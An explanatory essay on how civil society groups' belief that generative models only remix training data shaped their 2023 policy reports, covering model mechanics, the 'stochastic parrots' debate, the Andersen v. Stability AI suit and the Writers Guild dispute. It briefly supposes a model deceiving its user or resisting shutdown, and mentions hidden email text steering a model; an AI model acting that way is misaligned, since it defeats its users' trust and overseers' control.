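# How civil society's assumptions about AI capability shaped its early policy recommendations

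## The groups, the models and the pending laws in 2022

When text and image generators reached the general public in 2022, civil society groups (organisations outside government and business that campaign on public policy) began to publish reports and demands about them. These groups included consumer organisations, digital-rights groups and creators' unions. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States were still working out their first broad rules for AI. Many of the reports described a generative model (an AI system that learns from large amounts of text, images or sound to produce new examples) as only recombining its training material, with no grasp of what the words mean and no aims of its own. The best-known version of this description comes from a 2021 paper that likened language models to "stochastic parrots".

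The same reports mostly asked for rules on disinformation, labelling, privacy, copyright and corporate power, and most of them set aside systems that act on their own. The description of AI as a machine that only remixes may have shaped these priorities, since someone who believes it has little reason to worry about what the machine might do. But the groups' mandates, members and ways of working long predate ChatGPT, and could have led to much the same demands whatever anyone believed about the technology.

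### What the groups defend and how they press for laws

The Norwegian Consumer Council represents consumers. It dates from 1953, and according to *Forbrukerrådet*, a profile by BEUC, the European umbrella organisation of consumer groups, it has a staff of 130 and advises about 100,000 consumers a year. The council's report on generative AI, *Ghost in the machine* (2023), describes the organisation as publicly funded and independent. But the Norwegian government's *Consumer information* page explains that it is formally a state administrative body under a ministry, so "outside government" fits it only loosely. A body like this judges a chatbot much as it would judge a toaster or a loan, by whether the product is safe, whether the seller describes it honestly and whether the buyer can get redress.

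The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in Washington has worked on privacy, free expression and democratic values since 1994. According to its *About Us* page, EPIC files briefs in federal courts, appears before Congress, requests government records and sues to obtain them. EPIC also says it played a leading role in developing the privacy powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency.

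The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, studies the social consequences of AI and the companies behind it. Its research has a political purpose, and it says it wants to change commercial surveillance and the concentration of power in a few firms. In 2021, the FTC invited the institute's leaders to advise on AI. Since mid-2022 the institute has operated independently, with money from foundations and none from corporate donors.

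Creators' unions answer to members whose income is at stake. The Writers Guild of America West's *Guide to the Guild* describes the guild as a labour union, founded in 1933, that renegotiates its main contract with film and television producers every three years. The guild also determines writing credits, collects payments for reuse, follows legislation and runs a political action committee that helps elect sympathetic officials.

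Publishing reports is only one of the ways these groups try to influence the law. In April 2023 BEUC wrote to Europe's network of product-safety authorities about risks to consumers' mental health, and nine days later to the consumer-protection authorities about unfair commercial practices. A union can set rules by contract, without waiting for a legislature. In the 2023 talks the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which has more than 160,000 members, demanded informed consent and fair pay whenever a studio makes a "digital replica" of a performer (*An Important TV/Theatrical/Streaming Strike Update*). On 13 July its board announced a strike, when the writers were already on strike. The actors' and writers' unions had not struck at the same time in over 60 years, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Fighting Our Future*.

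Each route suits certain complaints. A letter to a product-safety network has to be about a product's risk to its users, and a union contract covers members' work. But the route did not determine what a group asked for. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, another Washington group, used an ordinary FTC complaint to ask for a moratorium on commercial versions of ChatGPT beyond GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time.

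The worries were not new either. In *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay, Schneier and Nathan Sanders sorted the public debate into "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors". The reformers concentrate on present-day bias, surveillance and working conditions, concerns the essay called "far older than modern AI technologies". Most of the groups here are closest to the reformers, although the essay was mainly about individual researchers, and Schneier and Sanders openly sympathised with the reformers.

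### How a model produces a sentence

A language model handles text one piece at a time. Given everything written so far, it assigns a probability to each word that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. (Strictly, the pieces are "tokens", which may be parts of words.)

Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the" and the next word can only be "sofa", with probability 0.6, "roof", with 0.3, or "piano", with 0.1. These numbers are invented, and a real model spreads its probabilities over many thousands of tokens. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.6, the next word is "sofa". If it is between 0.6 and 0.9, the next word is "roof", and if it is higher, "piano". A draw of 0.72 gives "roof", and the model then calculates what might follow "The cat slept on the roof".

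A setting called temperature, written T, controls how often the program picks unlikely words. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the same draw of 0.72 now gives "sofa". When T is close to zero, the program always picks the most likely word. Wolfram (2023), in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, reported that this produces flat and sometimes repetitive essays, and that a temperature of about 0.8 works best in practice, though no theory explained why. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

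A language model cannot look up its probabilities in a table of existing sentences, because it has to estimate them for sequences that appear nowhere in its data. Wolfram calculates that 40,000 common English words make 1.6 billion possible pairs and some 60 trillion possible triples, while the web holds perhaps a few hundred billion words and digitised books another hundred billion. The possible 20-word fragments outnumber the particles in the universe. A model must therefore do more than paste stored passages together, but the calculation doesn't show how deep the patterns go.

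The model acquires the patterns during training. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with "Mary had a little lamb". The model receives "Mary" and assigns probabilities to the next word. The training program compares these with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make "had" more likely. It then does the same with "Mary had", and so on through an enormous body of text. The error is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true word, so it is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9. By Wolfram's count, ChatGPT had 175 billion parameters.

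Training a model to predict text can also teach it other skills. CSET describes a 2017 project in which OpenAI trained a model only to predict product reviews, one character at a time. Part of the model became extremely good at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, which nobody had trained it to do, presumably because a review's mood helps to predict how it continues. Researchers agree that models form such internal representations of text, but they disagree fiercely about whether to call the result understanding.

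Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 learn to predict the random noise added to captioned pictures during training. To make a new picture, they start with pure noise and remove a little at a time, using the user's text prompt to guide each step.

### Training by reward

A model trained only to predict the next word, called a "base model", is awkward to use. *OpenAI's technology explained* (OpenAI, 2023) gives the example of asking the GPT-4 base model to "write a story about a princess". The model usually just extends the request, perhaps with "who loves horses", instead of writing the story. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training. People write sample answers and rate the model's own answers, and the developers train the model further on both. The rating part is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the standard version, a second model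 learns to imitate the human ratings, so that developers can score far more answers than people could read.

A second kind of reward does not depend on human preferences. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, or a program must pass a set of tests, software can check the result and reward the model if it is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, names this and human feedback as the two prominent forms of reinforcement learning. It also notes that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

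ChatGPT had already been trained on human preferences when it launched, so "it predicts the next word" was an incomplete description, though a fair one of how it produced sentences and of its first stage of training. The description became less complete when developers began rewarding models for answers that could be checked, because a model can earn that reward with a solution that no person ever wrote down.

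### Four terms

A model has memorised a training item if it can reproduce it nearly word for word or pixel for pixel. For example, a model given the opening of a much-copied software licence may continue it verbatim. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that such copying increases with the size of the model, the number of duplicates in the training data and the length of the prompt. The relationships were log-linear, meaning that each doubling of one of these factors adds about the same amount of copying. They concluded that memorisation was more common than researchers had believed and would probably get worse as models grew, unless developers acted against it. The groups that worried about copyright and privacy therefore had solid evidence for their concerns before ChatGPT existed.

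Generalisation is correct performance on cases that were not in the training data. It is often hard to distinguish from memorisation. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) illustrates this with the question "What is 2<sup>100</sup>?" A model that answers correctly may have memorised the number or, if it can do simple sums, worked it out. The answer alone does not show which, so a better test uses a sum that appears nowhere in the training data.

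Most real output falls somewhere between memorisation and generalisation. The survey *SoK* (2023), short for "systematisation of knowledge", arranges examples by how much generalisation they require: repeating a fact from the training data requires none, imitating a person's writing style requires some, and writing a new story requires a lot. The survey acknowledges that no clear line separates memorisation from generalisation. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of models that write code, cites research suggesting that memorisation may be a precondition for generalising well. Evidence that a model copies some things therefore does not prove that it only copies.

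An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. When asked to fix a program, an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can open the files, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try again. This ability depends on both the model and the software around it, which developers call scaffolding.

Misalignment means that a system pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. ChatGPT showed a mild form of this at launch, when OpenAI acknowledged that it was often wordy. OpenAI attributed this partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough, so their ratings rewarded padding that nobody wanted. The example does not assume that the model wants anything, which matters because many of the groups rejected talk of misalignment as talk about machines with desires.

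### What the public models could do in late 2022

In November 2022 the best public text models could write a passable short essay, answer many factual questions and produce a simple computer program. In CSET's examples, text-davinci-003, a model OpenAI released in the same week as ChatGPT, names the actress who played Rose in *Titanic* and writes a function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

The models also produced fluent text that was false. In November 2022, Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific text, and soon withdrew it because of its errors and biases. ChatGPT might respond that it did not know an answer, then give the answer when the question was slightly reworded. At launch it could not browse the web, run code or do anything outside the chat window, so describing it as a program that produced text and had no projects of its own matched what users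 saw.

Image generation was further along than video generation. Anyone could already use Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion to make images in a chosen style, and Stable Diffusion could run on a home computer with a fairly powerful graphics card, outside its maker's control. Meta and Google had shown systems that turned text into short clips, but the Norwegian Consumer Council noted that the public still had no access to them as of May 2023.

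### The policy calendar

The groups were writing to meet particular deadlines, the most important of which were for the EU's AI Act. In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, the Council (the national governments) and the Parliament each adopt a position, and the three then negotiate a final text. ChatGPT was released in the middle of that process. The United States had no comparable bill close to passage, so groups there turned to agencies, the White House and the states.

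- 2019: Texas and California passed early state laws against deceptive election deepfakes (AI-made audio, images or video that show a real person saying or doing something they did not).
- April 2021: The European Commission proposed the AI Act. It placed most duties on listed "high-risk" uses and only limited transparency duties on chatbots and deepfakes.
- October 2022: The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which was not binding.
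- December 2022: The EU Council adopted its position, which added rules for general-purpose AI, meaning systems usable for many tasks and as parts of other products.
- 25 April 2023: The FTC and three other US federal bodies announced that they would enforce existing law against discrimination and bias in automated systems.
- 11 May 2023: Two committees of the European Parliament approved duties for all providers of "foundation models", the Parliament's term for broadly trained models that others can adapt. The full Parliament adopted its position in June.
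- 30 October 2023: President Biden signed an executive order on AI, which included reporting duties for developers of the most powerful models.
- 1–2 November 2023: The UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The nations attending commissioned the series of scientific reviews to which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) contributed the latest edition.
- December 2023: EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024.
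- May 2024: Colorado enacted a broad state law on high-risk AI systems.

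## The claim that models only remix their training data, 2020 to early 2023

Calling a generative model a remixing machine combines three claims. The no-novelty claim is that a model's output only recombines its training material. The no-understanding claim is that a model handles the form of language without grasping meaning or truth. The no-agency claim is that a model has no aims, so its actions are really those of a person or a company. The academic critics of 2020 and 2021 wrote mainly about understanding. By early 2023, artists pursuing a lawsuit and screenwriters negotiating pay were putting the no-novelty claim first and stating it much more bluntly.

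### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The best-known argument for the no-understanding claim came from Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the computational linguist Alexander Koller. It grew out of a long Twitter quarrel in 2018 over whether anyone could learn meaning from text alone, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate. Bender and Koller's paper, *Climbing Towards NLU* (2020), won a prize at one of the field's main conferences. (NLU is natural language understanding.)

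Bender and Koller defined form as anything observable in language, such as marks on paper or bytes in a file. They defined meaning as a relation between those forms and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. They treated this relation as a set of pairs, each consisting of an expression and an intent. A language model's training text contains many expressions but no intents, and they argued that nobody could work out the pairing from the expressions alone.

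In the octopus thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and at first knows no English, but it excels at spotting statistical patterns. In time it can predict B's replies accurately. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

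O handles small talk well because it knows how B usually replied. Next, A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B always praised A's inventions, so O does too, and A is satisfied. Finally, an angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon from them. B's old replies don't help O here, because a good answer depends on knowing what sticks and bears are like. O fails, and A discovers the deception unless the bear kills A first.

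Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and got useless continuations. GPT-2 also failed simple sums. These results showed that GPT-2 was weak, but they did not show that no model could do better with the same kind of training, and later chatbots answer the bear question easily. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that the web is full of advice about bears, while the octopus had only two people's chat to learn from. The bear test therefore cannot settle the dispute, because defenders can attribute any success to the breadth of the training data and critics can attribute any failure to the model being too small.

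The argument also covered only systems that learn from form alone. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner given more than form might acquire some meaning, and discussed program code that comes with tests specifying the correct output. Developers later rewarded models for passing such tests, and image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. The octopus argument therefore applies better to GPT-2 than to most of the products that civil society groups were describing in 2023.

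### Stochastic parrots

The phrase "stochastic parrots" caught on after Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, whether language models could be too big. Timnit Gebru and her co-author Margaret Mitchell had led Google's team on the ethics of AI. Google objected to the paper, and Gebru left during the dispute. She said she was fired, while Google said she resigned. The paper lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", but the lecture slides in Bender (2022), *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, use her real name.

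"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has seen in training. The model combines them according to probabilities, hence "stochastic" (random), and without reference to meaning, hence "parrot". Bender and colleagues took the rest of their argument from the octopus thought experiment. In that argument, people understand one another by guessing at what the other person believes and intends, and they cannot help doing the same with a machine's text, so the reader supplies the coherence they find in it.

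This is mostly the claim that models don't understand language. "Stitching together" also suggests that they produce nothing new, but only loosely, since new sentences also consist of words and phrases that someone has used before. On agency, the paper said that models write without communicative intent, and that synthetic text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it. Its concern was this lack of accountability, and it did not discuss whether a model might one day pursue something.

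Much of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" did not depend on the claim that models only remix their training data. Its first concern was energy and money. It cited an estimate that training and tuning a single translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Its second concern was that text from the internet overrepresents some groups and their prejudices, and that developers were collecting more of it than anyone could document. The paper also warned that someone might extract personal details that a model had memorised. Bender and colleagues noted that this risk did not depend on how coherent the model's text seemed.

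"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" used its parrot metaphor to explain the harms that arise when people believe a machine's output. One example was a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "hurt them". Another was research showing that GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2, could write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist and so be used to fill extremist message boards cheaply. Both dangers grow as the text becomes more fluent, so the paper's concern with present harms did not depend on models being weak.

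"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" addressed its recommendations to researchers more than to lawmakers. Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to weigh the environmental and financial cost before training, to collect only as much data as they could document, and to consult the people a system might hurt. They also recommended "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes. They asked, without answering, whether developers could build in watermarks (hidden signals by which software can recognise AI text) and whether policy could regulate how the models were used. Their strongest warning was about systems that convincingly imitate people. They called work on such systems "a bright line in ethical AI development".

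### A blurry JPEG and a statistical engine

ChatGPT gave these ideas a mass audience. In February 2023 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang published the essay "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web" in the *New Yorker*. A JPEG file saves space by throwing away detail, and the computer fills in something plausible when it displays the picture. Willison (2023), a programmer who wrote about the essay the same day, called the analogy brilliant and summarised the filling-in as "grammatically correct interpolation". To interpolate is to estimate a missing value from its neighbours, such as estimating 19 degrees at four o'clock from readings of 18 at three and 20 at five.

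Chiang uses an analogy to explain why a chatbot's mistakes are hard to see. His essay opens with a German building firm whose photocopier changed the numbers on a floor plan. The copy showed the same area for three rooms of different sizes, because the machine had classed their labels as similar and stored only one. Readers would have noticed a smudge, but the incorrect numbers were printed clearly.

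The comparison to compression is weaker as an argument that models cannot understand, and Chiang saw the difficulty. The best way to compress a million sums is to learn how to add and throw the sums away. A program that compressed text well enough would have to find the rules behind it, and compression would then no longer be the opposite of understanding. As evidence that ChatGPT had not got that far, Chiang pointed out that models of its kind did small sums well and large ones badly, as one would expect from a system that had seen many small sums and never found the rule. This was good evidence in early 2023, but only about that generation of models.

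A month later the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull wrote an essay in the *New York Times*. Fortune (2023) reported that they called chatbots "marvels of machine learning" but denied that the chatbots resembled human minds. Oceanit (2023), the company where Watumull worked, quoted the essay's description of ChatGPT as "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". Chomsky and his colleagues saw the mark of intelligence as explanation, the ability to say what could and could not be the case as well as what is. They argued that a system explains nothing if it can learn a false or impossible pattern as readily as a true one.

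They also made a prediction that anyone could check. They suggested that a program working from patterns might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can talk to John. The program might take it to mean that John refuses to talk, by analogy with sentences such as "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill". On agency, they complained that ChatGPT refused to take moral positions and shifted the responsibility to its creators.

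### The artists' collage tool

Three artists had already taken a stronger version of this claim to court. On 13 January 2023, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Midjourney, DeviantArt and Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion (Center for Art Law, *Artificial Intelligence and Artists' Intellectual Property*, 2024). In *Stable Diffusion litigation*, Butterick (2023), one of their lawyers, publicly called Stable Diffusion "a 21st-century collage tool" that remixes the works of millions of artists. The complaint became an exhibit in a separate suit and is in that suit's court file, Justia's *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Inc* (2023).

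The complaint gave a technical account in four steps.

1. In training, a program adds noise to a picture little by little and records how the picture changes. Running the record backwards restores the picture.
2. The model stores such a record for every training picture. It therefore holds a slightly degraded copy of each, much like a folder of billions of JPEGs.
3. The model can blend these compressed copies mathematically. The lawyers borrowed an illustration from a 2020 research paper in which two photographs of faces merge into a third, convincing face.
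4. A text prompt selects the copies whose captions match its words, and the model blends them.

The lawyers concluded from this that every output is a "derivative work", the legal term for a work based on an earlier one, such as a translation or a film of a novel. They conceded that no output was likely to closely match any particular training picture, but they held that the system could only blend those pictures because it received no other visual information.

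The artists also argued that Stable Diffusion lacked understanding, and so predicted that it would struggle with "a dog wearing a baseball cap while eating ice cream". They reasoned that the training pictures included many dogs, caps and ice creams but probably no picture with all three, and that the system "can never exceed the limitations of its Training Images". The samples attached to their filing only partly supported this. Every dog seemed to be wearing a cap, and although two seemed to be eating meat, one seemed to be eating ice cream, which was a small counterexample to the prediction.

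Within about a week, the copyright lawyer's blog Copyright Lately published a detailed rebuttal, *Artists Attack AI* (2023). It reported that Midjourney produced a serviceable picture from the dog prompt in about fifteen seconds. It also pointed out that the Stable Diffusion model took up about 5 gigabytes, while its training set held about 5 billion pictures. That is about one byte per picture, enough to record one of 256 shades of grey for a single pixel. Even for the 600 million pictures that, according to the complaint, Stability used for more concentrated training, that is only about eight bytes each.

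The mechanics also count against the complaint. During training, a program mixes a picture with fresh random noise according to a simple formula:

noisy picture = √*a* × picture + √(1 − *a*) × noise

When *a* is close to 1, the picture is nearly clean, and when it is close to 0, the picture is almost all noise. Training reduces the squared error of the model's estimate of the noise. Training on each picture adjusts the same parameters, and the model keeps no separate record of any picture. Researchers made the blended faces for a demonstration by supplying two photographs and mixing them. When a model generates a picture from a text prompt, it is given no photographs and does not look any up.

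The artists were partly right, though. A model that reduced this error to the minimum possible on a fixed set of pictures would produce only those pictures. Real models produce others partly because they are too small to fit the whole set. The one-byte calculation proves only that a model cannot hold every picture. It could easily hold a few thousand, so *Copyright Lately* went too far in asserting that the file contained no copies. Researchers soon recovered near-copies of some pictures from Stable Diffusion that had appeared many times in its training data.

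The best-funded version of the rebuttal came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank founded in 2006. ITIF describes itself as independent and nonpartisan, with money from companies, foundations and individuals. In July 2026, its *Our Supporters* listed Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic and Apple among those giving more than $10,000 a year. The 2023 list may have differed, but several of these companies clearly gain if training on copyrighted work needs no permission.

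In March 2023, ITIF's *Critics of Generative AI Are Worrying About the Wrong IP Issues* argued that training needs no permission. Daniel Castro wrote in it that generative systems "do not produce remixes of existing content" but build complex prediction models from their data. This description matches how the systems work and what *Copyright Lately* wrote, so ITIF's funding is no reason to reject it. Castro's policy conclusion also relied on an analogy between a model learning from pictures and a person learning from them, who needs no permission to look. That analogy is at least as contestable as the collage comparison, because a person studying paintings doesn't copy five billion files. Castro did accept that lawmakers should act against impersonation, forgeries and outputs that infringe copyright.

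The collage account helped the artists' case because, if every output is a derivative work, nobody has to compare outputs with originals one by one, and a single class action can cover millions of artists. Without it, the artists would have to show "substantial similarity" between an output and an earlier work. *Copyright Lately* noted that the courts that would hear the case require this similarity, which the complaint had more or less conceded was missing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) warned in February that the collage description "may not capture how such generators actually work" and that the outcome might depend on how the court saw the technology.

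The first ruling supported this point. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the case but let the artists amend their complaint, and told them to support the compressed-copies allegation with plausible facts, according to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*. Fenwick's *Artist’s Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* explains that the complaint did not make clear whether Stable Diffusion contains actual copies. The surviving claim, that Stability had copied Andersen's pictures to train the model, does not depend on how the model works afterwards.

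The artists filed a new complaint in November. Akin Gump's *Amended Complaints Filed in Copyright Cases* (2023) reports that the judge had asked them to identify the works involved and to be more definite about whether the outputs resembled those works. In August 2024 Judge Orrick let the copyright claims proceed, including the theory that the model itself contains protected work. He found the allegations plausible but did not decide whether they were true. The most recent filing listed in The Fashion Law's *Andersen, et al., v. Stability AI Ltd., et al* is a further amended complaint of 31 October 2024.

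### The Writers Guild's regurgitation

The Writers Guild of America made the claim in response to anger over its own position on AI. In March 2023 *Variety* reported that the Guild would let studios and writers use AI as long as it did not affect pay or credits. Many writers were furious, according to ForkLog (2023). The Guild replied on Twitter on 22 March that "AI software does not create anything" and only generates "a regurgitation" of its input. It added that the software cannot tell copyrighted from public-domain material or sign a certificate of authorship, and called plagiarism a feature of the process.

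August (2023), a screenwriter on the guild's negotiating committee, explains in *My history with AI* that the actual proposal was to define AI text in the contract as neither "literary material" nor "source material". If a chatbot's draft counted as source material, a writer who reworked it could lose part of the credit and the pay. Under the proposal, a studio could still show a writer AI text for reference, as it might a Wikipedia article, but could not assign the writer to adapt it.

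The guild's demand did not depend on the claim that AI cannot produce anything new. A studio would have had no reason to give writers AI drafts it believed were worthless, and the guild feared that studios would find the drafts good enough. If the guild had believed that AI could write an original screenplay, it would have had more reason to make the same demand. The slogan reassured angry members and supported the view that a machine's text has no author. In the artists' suit, by contrast, the central legal theory depended on the collage account.

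### How the three claims come apart

| Text | No novelty | No understanding | No agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | No | Central | No |
| Bender and colleagues | Loosely, in "stitching together" | Central | Partly: no intent behind the text |
| Chiang, February 2023 | Central | Partly, for models of the time | No |
| Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, March 2023 | Partly: no original explanations | Central | Partly: no moral stance |
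| Artists' complaint, January 2023 | Central | Yes | Only in the word "tool" |
| Writers Guild, March 2023 | Central | Partly | Partly: no legal authorship |

The claim that models lack agency is the least explicit in these texts, but it is the one that would justify setting aside systems that act on their own. It doesn't follow from comparing models to parrots or collages, though a reader could easily have inferred it because neither seems able to plan. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment understands no English, yet it has a motive, cuts a cable and deceives A.

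A system that only recombines known steps can still carry them out, and it can do damage without understanding what damage is. A real example is the program that a graduate student, Robert Morris, released in 1988, which copied itself from one computer to the next. The program produced nothing new and understood nothing, but it overloaded thousands of machines because Morris had misjudged how often it should reinfect them.

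Novelty does not require understanding either. In 2006 NASA flew an antenna whose bent shape came from a program that varied designs at random and kept those that performed best. Understanding also does not imply having aims, because a system might understand a great deal and do nothing except answer questions. The claims can still be evidence for one another. Someone who thinks a model has no grasp of the world may reasonably expect it to be bad at long tasks in unfamiliar settings, but that is a forecast about ability, and better models could prove it wrong.

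Testing the no-novelty claim requires specifying what it rules out. In its strong form, the claim implies that outputs can be traced to particular sources and that models should fail on problems whose solutions are absent from their training data, including any that no person has solved. In its weak form, it says only that outputs draw on patterns learned from earlier work. The weak form cannot be refuted, but it is also true of most human work and gives no reason to expect any particular limit. The artists' lawyers moved between the two forms, conceding that outputs match no single picture while insisting that the system could never go beyond the pictures it was trained on.

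If the claim that models don't understand language is right, they should do well on familiar wording but worse when someone rephrases a question or removes an accidental clue, as Bender and colleagues said had already happened with language tests. They should also be able to do small sums but fail at long ones. But if "understanding" requires access to a speaker's intentions, as in Bender and Koller's definition, someone could accept any amount of correct behaviour and still deny that the model understands, so the claim may be true but of very little use for predicting what a model can do.

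The no-agency claim can be read as a moral claim or a behavioural one. The moral claim is that people and companies remain responsible for what their systems do. A court convicted Morris, for example, rather than his program. Experiments can't test this claim. The behavioural claim is that a model does only what its instructions and design call for, and that any harmful action can be traced to someone who wanted it. It would be evidence against this claim if a model deceived its user or resisted being switched off during an ordinary task, without anyone asking it to.

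## What the advocacy reports of 2023 and 2024 said and demanded

Three long reports on generative AI appeared within nine weeks in the spring of 2023. The first came from Public Citizen, an American consumer organisation that lobbies, goes to court and has more than 500,000 members and supporters. *Sorry in Advance!* (Claypool and Hunt, 2023), published on 18 April, listed harms that the rush to release chatbots was causing or might soon cause. The title comes from Snapchat's announcement of its chatbot My AI, in which the company apologised in advance for the bot's "many deficiencies".

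EPIC followed in May with *Generative AI's Impact & Paths Forward* (Fergusson, Fitzgerald et al., 2023), which sorted the harms using two existing classifications, one of privacy harms and one of harms from algorithms. The Norwegian Consumer Council published *Ghost in the machine* on 20 June, six days after the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act. The Council's launch announcement, *New report* (2023), lists 14 other organisations that joined in, including the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties.

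The three groups listed much the same harms but differed in how they described AI models and in what they wanted done. Their demands did not vary consistently with their descriptions, so the description of AI as a remixing machine cannot by itself explain the demands.

### How the groups described the technology

The Norwegian Consumer Council gave the fullest version of the remix description. It first explained, accurately, that a model detects patterns and relationships in its training data and uses them to predict the next word of a sentence or the next feature of an image. It then added that one could also call this a complex "mash-up" of the training content. Eight pages later it wrote that the models are "fundamentally designed to reproduce existing material", qualified this with "although in potentially novel ways", and acknowledged that an output might look completely new. The council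 used the wording of the strong no-novelty claim, but its qualifications reduced this to the weak one.

The council used the claim mainly to argue that models reproducing existing material will also reproduce its prejudices. One of its examples was that image generators tended to show manual labourers for "African workers" and people in white-collar jobs for "European workers". The conclusion is sound, but it doesn't depend on the mash-up claim. A model that generalised very well from a skewed set of pictures would still produce skewed results, so the argument about bias holds even if the council was wrong about novelty.

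The council categorically denied that language models understand language. It compared a language model to the word prediction on a phone, which might continue "I love" with "you" or "coffee". It said a more sophisticated model might choose "pasta" because the conversation was about Italian food. The council then quoted the "stochastic parrots" definition. With the pasta example, the council seems to have conceded more than it intended, since keeping track of what a conversation is about is part of what people ordinarily mean by understanding it.

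The Norwegian Consumer Council also made a moral version of the no-agency claim, writing that models have "no understanding, mind, or intention of their own" but that the decision to build and use them is still political. In the launch announcement it went further, stating that generative AI cannot "learn" new skills by itself. In one sense that was true of the chatbots then on sale, because a conversation did not change their parameters. But training can give a model abilities that nobody set out to teach, as OpenAI had found in 2017 with its model for predicting product reviews.

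Fergusson and colleagues focused on truth. They quoted the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who called ChatGPT a "bullshit generator", by which he meant, fairly precisely, that its developers train it to produce plausible text and that true statements are a side effect. This description of what the training rewards doesn't imply any limit on what a model can do.

They wrote that chatbots "cannot (yet) develop their own novel malware from scratch", but that hackers with little skill could soon use them to make malicious code and adjust it for maximum effect. They added that the tools might learn from repeated exposure to malware and come up with more novel kinds that security systems would miss. This contradicts the strong claim that models cannot produce anything new.

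In *Sorry in Advance!*, Claypool and Hunt described tools that find patterns in huge amounts of content so that users can prompt them for new content. Like the other groups, they held that these tools lack understanding, and wrote that true and false "mean nothing" to a system trained to produce likely sequences of words. They also made the most absolute statement about agency in any of the three reports, writing that human minds and human agency are "behind every action and direction an A ...".

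In *The Risks of AI and What We Can Do*, Public Citizen's president, Weissman (2023), told members that trained computers can "generate their own content" and did not mention remixing. His example was a picture of dogs playing baseball. Earlier that year, the artists' lawyers had chosen a dog in a baseball cap eating ice cream as something an image generator would struggle to draw.

### What they set aside

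The Norwegian Consumer Council explained why it left out artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that can perform intellectual tasks at a level comparable to human beings. It wrote that such a system should be able to think and reason, and that generative models "have no such capacities". AGI did not exist, and there were serious disputes about whether anyone could ever build it. The council also feared that talk of distant catastrophe would distract lawmakers from current problems, an argument many groups made that year.

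Here a belief about the technology shaped the agenda, and the council openly gave it as a reason, but it was not the only reason. For a consumer organisation, it might have been enough that AGI did not exist, whatever it thought of the existing models. The council also knew that Microsoft researchers had reported signs of AGI in one of their company's systems, and it reasonably objected that outsiders could not check this without access to the model, which they did not have.

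The non-existence of AGI is a good reason to leave it out of a study of products on sale in May 2023, but a weaker reason to leave it out of advice on laws that would govern AI for years. The council asked for "future proof" legislation that would keep authorities from falling behind the technology. For that purpose, how fast models were changing mattered more than whether current ones could reason, and the council's only comment on the pace of change was that nobody could know for certain how the technology would develop.

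Leaving out AGI does not explain every gap in the council's demands. In its pages on security, the council mentioned that criminals could use text generators to write malware and that models built for drug discovery might help someone design biological weapons. Neither danger requires AGI, yet the council made no specific demand about either in its final chapter. Only the general duties to assess and reduce risks would cover them. A simpler explanation is that biological weapons are outside a consumer organisation's remit. The same pages describe how hidden text in an email can make a model take certain actions. This later became a familiar problem with agents, but the council treated it as one security flaw among others.

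Fergusson and colleagues argued the point less. In their introduction they called "existential" risks speculative and long-term, described them as robots replacing people and finally taking over, as in *I, Robot*, and moved on to what legislators were doing. They did not base this on any claim about what models could do.

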